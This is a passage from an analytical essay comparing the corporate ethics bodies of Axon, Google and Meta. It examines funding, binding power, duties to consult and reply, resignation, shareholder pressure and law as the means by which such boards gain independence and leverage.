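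Meta did not ask the board for an advisory opinion first, and had no obligation to. It is unclear whether Meta warned the board privately. When the board ruled on a group of related cases in April, it criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its normal procedure, without publishing any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. It asked Meta to now assess how the changes affect the human rights of LGBTQ people, immigrants and people in poorer regions, and to compare Community Notes with fact-checking.

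Meta answered on 20 June, within the deadline. According to Meta, in August 2026 it was still "assessing feasibility" on all of these requests, as well as on a request to remove the word "transgenderism" from its rules. That same day in June, it had refused two other recommendations from that group of cases and accepted several smaller ones, such as adding a word to its list of Polish slurs. Although Meta had a duty to reply, the board still had no decision on its main requests after more than a year.

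Meta later consulted the board about expanding Community Notes outside the United States. The board advised it on how to decide which countries to leave out, and in June 2026 Meta said it would follow the advice in part. This was real consultation before a launch, but Meta had already made the more important choice in the United States.

### Funding in 2026

In April 2025, Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of Meta's Oversight Board, told Reuters that he had no reason to think Meta had soured on the board (*Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). A year later, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might end it after that. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the board. One option was for the trust to set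 up a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

On 28 May the Oversight Board announced new funding to keep it running through 2028. Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would also keep referring cases and responding to recommendations. Reuters reported that the new funding was $13 million. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. The smaller figure is consistent with Platformer's report of cuts, though money left in the trust may make up some of the difference.

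The trust protects the board from punishment for a particular ruling, because Meta cannot reclaim what it has paid. The co-chairs criticized Meta over elections five months after the new funding, so the board was evidently still willing to embarrass the company, but its members know that Meta will decide whether to renew the funding.

### Where the comparison is weak

Meta's board reviews posts after they are published, while Axon's board reviewed products before launch. If the Oversight Board orders Meta to restore a post, Meta can comply with almost no effect on its business. A binding ruling against Taser drones would have ended a product line. Meta's willingness to be bound on single posts is therefore poor evidence that Axon, or any other company, would accept a veto over what it sells. The Oversight Board has argued that companies should ask for outside advice while they are designing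 products, which is when Axon's board gave much of its advice.

The Oversight Board's policy recommendations to Meta are a closer match for what Axon's board did, since both companies were free to reject the advice. Axon had promised to consult its board beforehand, but not to respond to its advice. Meta had promised only to respond. Both companies then took a major step without asking for their board's advice. Axon's board members could say that the company had broken its promise, and nine of them left. Meta had not promised to consult its board, so the board could only criticise the changes afterwards, in cases that happened to raise them.

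Google's council, ATEAC, is harder to compare with Axon's board or Meta's Oversight Board because it never gave any advice. It mainly shows how a company can lose a council soon after setting it up.

| | Axon's AI Ethics Board | Google's ATEAC | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Axon chose the first members; sitting members then suggested and ratified new ones | Google | Facebook chose the first co-chairs, who chose the other founders with it; trustees formally appoint |
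| Who pays | Axon, directly | Google announced no separate funding | Meta, through an irrevocable trust |
| Scope | Policing technology, especially before launch | Questions arising under Google's AI Principles | Posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads; advice on policy; a trial of account reviews from 2026 |
| Binding power | None | None | Over individual posts, unless compliance could break the law |
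| Duty to consult | Yes, under Axon's operating principles | None announced | None before policy changes; Meta may ask for an opinion |
| Duty to reply | None in the operating principles | None announced | Yes, publicly and within 60 days |
| Publication | Three reports, and a fourth by the members who resigned | Google planned one report; the council closed first | Decisions, recommendations, annual reports and a public tracker |
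| How it ended or stands | Nine of twelve members resigned in June 2022; the board disbanded | Google closed it after nine days, before it met | Still working, with funding through 2028 |

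## What would give an ethics board independence and leverage?

An ethics board is independent to the extent that its members, money, staff, agenda and publications are outside the company's control. It has leverage if it can impose consequences on the company for ignoring its advice. Axon's board was fairly independent but had little leverage, and the people who served on it or worked for it have drawn different lessons from that.

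### What the board's own people concluded

In 2019, when relations with Axon were good, the Axon AI Ethics Board published advice for boards at other companies. Most of it was about access. It said a board should see a product before design work begins and give advice repeatedly, since members need time to absorb technical information, confer and ask follow-up questions. Outside staff helped the members run their own meetings. The members admitted that eleven people could not represent the public, and they wanted Axon to tell the public more about its research and the shortcomings of existing technology.

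These are sensible rules for a board whose company wants advice. Axon followed most of them with Project ION, but they didn't help once Rick Smith had decided to go ahead without asking the board. Early access also had a drawback, since members who saw a product sooner had to keep quiet about it for longer.

Even in 2019, the board did not think ethics boards were enough. It wrote that private companies could not be left to regulate themselves entirely, and it asked federal, state and local governments to legislate on face recognition. It thought the courts were too slow to rely on, and it pointed out that a judge's warrant does not protect against mass surveillance.

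Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington and one of the nine who resigned, made a similar argument to The Markup in 2023. He said ethics is subjective and not binding, so commercial pressure can easily override it, and "law needs to be a backstop". Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project who worked with the board, was more sceptical. He found it "very problematic" to rely on companies to set up boards to deal with the harms of their own products. He also complained that companies sell policing products by claiming safety benefits that often nobody has independently tested.

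Calo's view allows for a good ethics board subordinate to the law. Isaacs's objection is harder to answer because the company would still write the board's charter, even if it wrote a better one.

### Five design choices

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out the choices a company faces. They had developers of the most advanced AI in mind, but drew examples from Axon, Google and Meta. They favour some options but think the right design depends too much on context to recommend a single one.

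- *Responsibilities.* A board can advise the company's directors, oversee releases, help assess risks, review how the company manages them, interpret its ethics principles or hear from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues consider the decision to release a product one of the best points at which to intervene. They also want the board to have a direct line to the directors, who can replace senior executives. Axon's operating principles gave its board no such line, so when the chief executive himself overrode the process, the board had nobody above him to turn to.
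- *Legal structure.* A board that is a separate legal entity can sign a contract that binds the company. Management can disband an internal committee whenever it likes. Of the three bodies, only Meta's Oversight Board has a structure of this kind.
- *Membership.* The company should give the choice of first members to people with enough time and expertise, often a special committee. The board should then choose its own successors, and nobody should be able to remove members for their decisions. Google's council failed at the first appointments. Axon's board came closer to this advice, since sitting members helped choose later ones.
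- *Decision-making.* A board that needs too large a majority will tend to do nothing, and one that cannot call a meeting at short notice cannot handle an emergency. Axon's board managed both its vote on ION and its emergency meeting. Its procedure worked, but Axon was free to ignore the result.
- *Resources.* Money should reach the board indirectly and years in advance, as it does through Meta's trust. Information should come from several sources, because a company may withhold facts, slant them or bury them in long documents.

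Schuett and colleagues think that a board whose decisions bind the company is probably more effective, and that creating one is a more credible commitment to safety and ethics. They expect many companies to refuse because it would reduce their own power, and note that the law may limit how much power a company can hand over. Even a company bound by contract could break the contract and accept the legal liability. These judgments rest on reasoning rather than a comparison of boards, and only one binding board existed, so there was little to compare.

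### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Better design would not satisfy critics who think such boards exist to protect the company. This is usually called ethics washing, which means using ethics bodies or language to look responsible or delay regulation without changing conduct. Elettra Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2021), written before the drone dispute, applies moral philosophy to the charge and discusses all three bodies.

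Bietti, a legal scholar then at Harvard, makes three objections to ethics work inside companies. First, this work does society little good because it must stay within the existing business model. When IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition in June 2020, for example, it was responding to political pressure after George Floyd's death, not to its own ethics process. Second, the work loses its value as moral inquiry if the people doing it may correct a racially biased algorithm but may not ask whether the police should have it at all. Third, even a useful board can mislead the public into thinking a company has settled a contested question. Bietti thought Meta's board would draw attention to the moderation of posts while the company went on designing its news feed as it pleased.

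Axon's board only partly fits this account. Its members did ask whether the police should have face recognition on body cameras, and whether anyone should arm a drone. They also did not help Axon put off regulation. Their report on licence plate readers called for immediate regulation by communities and governments, according to The ALI Adviser's *As Axon Eyes Entry into ALPR Market*. But Bietti was right that a company can benefit from the appearance of scrutiny. While overriding the board, Smith cited its public dissent as proof that it was not a whitewash.

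Bietti also criticises the opposite mistake, which she calls ethics bashing: seeing what companies do in the name of ethics and concluding that ethics itself is empty or merely a weak substitute for law. She answers that laws express moral choices too, and that condemning ethics washing is itself a moral argument. She proposes moving the work outside companies, giving it a wider remit and funding it mostly from elsewhere. The former members' report on ION comes close to this, since they published it after they had left and Axon no longer had a board to manage.

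### Should outsiders hold a veto?

A veto would have given Axon's board the most leverage. The business scholars Wade and Yokoi (2022) make the company's case against one, stating that no business can give a veto to an advisory board made up largely of outsiders. Executives answer to shareholders if a product fails or a competitor reaches the market first, whereas an outside adviser loses nothing by saying no. An adviser may therefore be too cautious, which could harm the public as well as the company. The four members who supported the ION pilot, for example, thought it might save lives.

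Letting eight people stop a product for good would also create a problem of legitimacy. Nobody elected the members of Axon's board, civil rights groups had questioned its standing from the beginning, and the board itself thought such a decision belonged to the public.

These are good arguments against an absolute veto, but they don't show that executives should decide alone. Commercial responsibility gives a company a reason to sell, and the people whom police might shoot with a flying Taser have more at stake than the shareholders, though they bear no commercial responsibility either. Schuett and colleagues suggest a weaker power than a veto, in which directors can override the ethics board if they reach the same majority. Under that rule, after the eight-to-four vote on ION, two thirds of Axon's directors would have had to vote for the pilot. The company would have kept the final decision,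 but its directors would have had to take responsibility for it on the record.

A right to delay would burden a company even less. If the board had been able to hold up the June 2022 announcement for, say, sixty days, Axon would have lost very little, because the product was years away. Delay could do harm in a real emergency, so a company would want an exception for emergencies. The company and the board would then argue about what counts as one, and Smith would surely have said that Uvalde did.

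### Duties to consult, reply and publish

Axon had a duty to consult the board, and the board could claim that the company had wronged it mainly because Axon breached that duty. But the operating principles set no minimum notice, provided no penalty and named nobody to judge whether Axon had complied. They also left room to argue about when a "launch" begins. A stronger clause would apply before any public announcement and set a notice period. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, for example, get at least eight weeks' notice of in-person board meetings and, except in an emergency, two days' notice of remote ones.

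A board that is only consulted can also lack influence, because the company can ignore its advice. According to WIRED's *Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*, Axon asked the board about a drone pilot in 2021 and again in May 2022, and a majority opposed it both times. Axon had no obligation to address the board's concerns, but Barry Friedman, the board's chair, told WIRED that going ahead without doing so was dismissive of the board.

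A duty to reply would have filled that gap. Wade and Yokoi cite the drug company Merck, whose rules require a written explanation whenever its leaders reject its digital ethics panel's advice. This seems the best arrangement for both sides, because the company keeps control and the board gets an answer it can examine. In Axon's case, Smith would have had to explain why he thought some 18,000 police agencies could be trusted with the weapon. But a written answer has much more force if the public can read it, and Wade and Yokoi do not say whether Merck publishes its explanations. Meta must reply publicly to its board, yet it has spent more than a year "assessing" some of the board's main requests, so a deadline should apply to the decision as well as to the first response.

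The right to publish matters most when a company has no duty to reply, because it lets a board take its case to others. Biometric Update's *Axon creates AI focused ethics board* reported that Axon promised one or two public reports a year when it set up its board. The board published three in four years. Having to keep unannounced products confidential probably limited its leverage more than the number of reports did. Axon had a legitimate interest in protecting its trade secrets, and members believed the confidentiality agreements made its engineers more candid. A compromise would be to let a board disclose, after a fixed period, that it had advised against a type of product, without describing the design.

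### Resignation

Board members can resign without a charter clause that lets them, and no company can take that option away. When they resign, the company loses the benefit of their reputations, and the press takes notice. In Bietti's terms, they also stop lending legitimacy to something they think is wrong. Friedman told The Record that people in civil liberties and racial justice groups wrote to him after the resignations to say it was good that the board had done the work and that it had stopped when it did.

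Members can threaten to resign while the company has some reason to keep them, but once they leave, they lose that leverage and the company can appoint a more agreeable board. The threat is also hard to use well. If members make it over every disagreement, they will soon have to leave or back down, but if they have already accepted many defeats, they may not seem serious. Axon had rejected the board's advice before without losing anyone, so Smith may not have expected nine resignations. The threat might have worked if members had agreed to resign over a breach of the duty to consult and had told him so before the announcement, but they resigned afterwards, when they could only punish the breach.

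The nine members who resigned also gave up a great deal. In their resignation statement, published by the Policing Project, they wrote that membership had given them an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were making and, more importantly, what they were thinking of making. They had used it to inform the public and legislators and to propose practical solutions. At their urging, Axon had also created a Community Advisory Coalition, in which community leaders gave their views on the company's products.

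Mecole Jordan-McBride, who had voted for the ION pilot and then resigned, told The Record she hoped and prayed the members of the new council were "asking the hard questions", but she no longer had any way to find out.

Staying has drawbacks too, because members who remained after such a breach would have shown Axon that it could ignore its promise. Their access would have become less useful each time it did. The nine had good reason to resign, but they got only a pause, and it is unclear what caused it or how long it would last.

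### Staff, shareholders and legislators

Advisers have more leverage when other people can act on what they say. Employees are the most useful allies in the short term, because they know what the company is planning. An Axon employee gave Friedman his two days' warning. Google's staff got a council shut down with a petition, although in that case they opposed it.

A single employee has much less power. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee recalls sending a proposal to the AI lab's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Nothing came of it before Google signed a deal with the Pentagon, which the writer says contained no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The writer had warned that Google would sign, and resigned when it did. This is only one person's account, but as with Axon's board, access to the company's leaders did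 not bring influence over the company.

Shareholders can make formal proposals to the company, a power the ethics board lacked. The Jubitz Family Foundation proposed an end to the drone work, calling the announcement a "tremendous failure of management's self-governance procedures" and warning of lawsuits and damage to Axon's reputation. Axon answered at length, and The Markup quoted its estimate that drones and better handheld Tasers together might avert up to 72 percent of fatal police shootings. The proposal did not stop the drone work, but one investor obtained a public, written defence of it, which the operating principles never entitled the board to demand.

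Campaigners can also press a company directly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, where board member Jennifer Lynch worked, urged people to ask Smith hard questions in his online session on 3 June. EFF (2022) later described police suppliers as "another pressure point" at a time when the police themselves are hard to hold to account. Lynch sat on the board in a personal capacity, so the foundation could campaign against Axon while she advised the company. But this pressure depends on public attention, and Axon resumed the drone project once that attention had faded.

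Legislators can give an ethics board more lasting leverage because they can turn its advice into law. The resigning members credited the board with getting Axon to promote legislation on licence plate readers, and campaigners in California cited Axon's refusal to use face recognition when arguing for a ban.

### Law as the backstop

A law also binds Axon's competitors, which no company board can do. Without one, if Axon holds back on ethical grounds, a less scrupulous competitor may take the business, as some board members feared would happen with armed drones. In MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*, Friedman observed that industries often ask for regulation when companies struggle to coordinate without breaking antitrust law. NYU's *Who Will Police Police Drones?* (2018) quotes him as saying that police technology was "screaming for regulation", and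 describes his early idea of combining outside audits, self-regulation and warrants for unusual uses of drones.

One of the board's safeguards for ION would have required authorisation from a police agency's legislature. This would have given the veto to elected representatives, who have a better claim to it than outside experts or Axon's executives. But the safeguard was only a promise by Axon, which could have dropped it. When the former members published their report in January 2023, Calo said in the Policing Project's announcement that it was "past time for specific rules" on police use of drones and other robots.

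Rules can fail too. The Edmonton trial went ahead while the police and Alberta's privacy commissioner disagreed about whether the province's privacy law required her approval or only required the police to send her an assessment. The police had to consult her, but it was unclear whether they had to wait for her answer, which is the same weakness as in Axon's operating principles. But neither the police nor Axon can dissolve her office, which gives her an advantage over Axon's board.

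Salomé Viljoen, writing in the same journal issue as Bietti, *Technology Ethics in Action*, warns against expecting too much of law. She argues that industry can capture law as it can capture ethics, and that existing law helped create the technology industry's problems. Because voluntary boards are even easier to capture, her argument is a reason to look closely at what a law requires rather than to prefer such boards.

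A newer model comes from Illinois, which in July 2026 became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large developers of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Legislators did not write this law for companies like Axon, and it would not have required an audit of a Taser drone. A legislature could require similar audits of police suppliers, and a company that lost patience with its auditors could not end them. But an audit of Axon would not have settled the disagreement over ION, which was mainly about the police agencies that would use the weapon.
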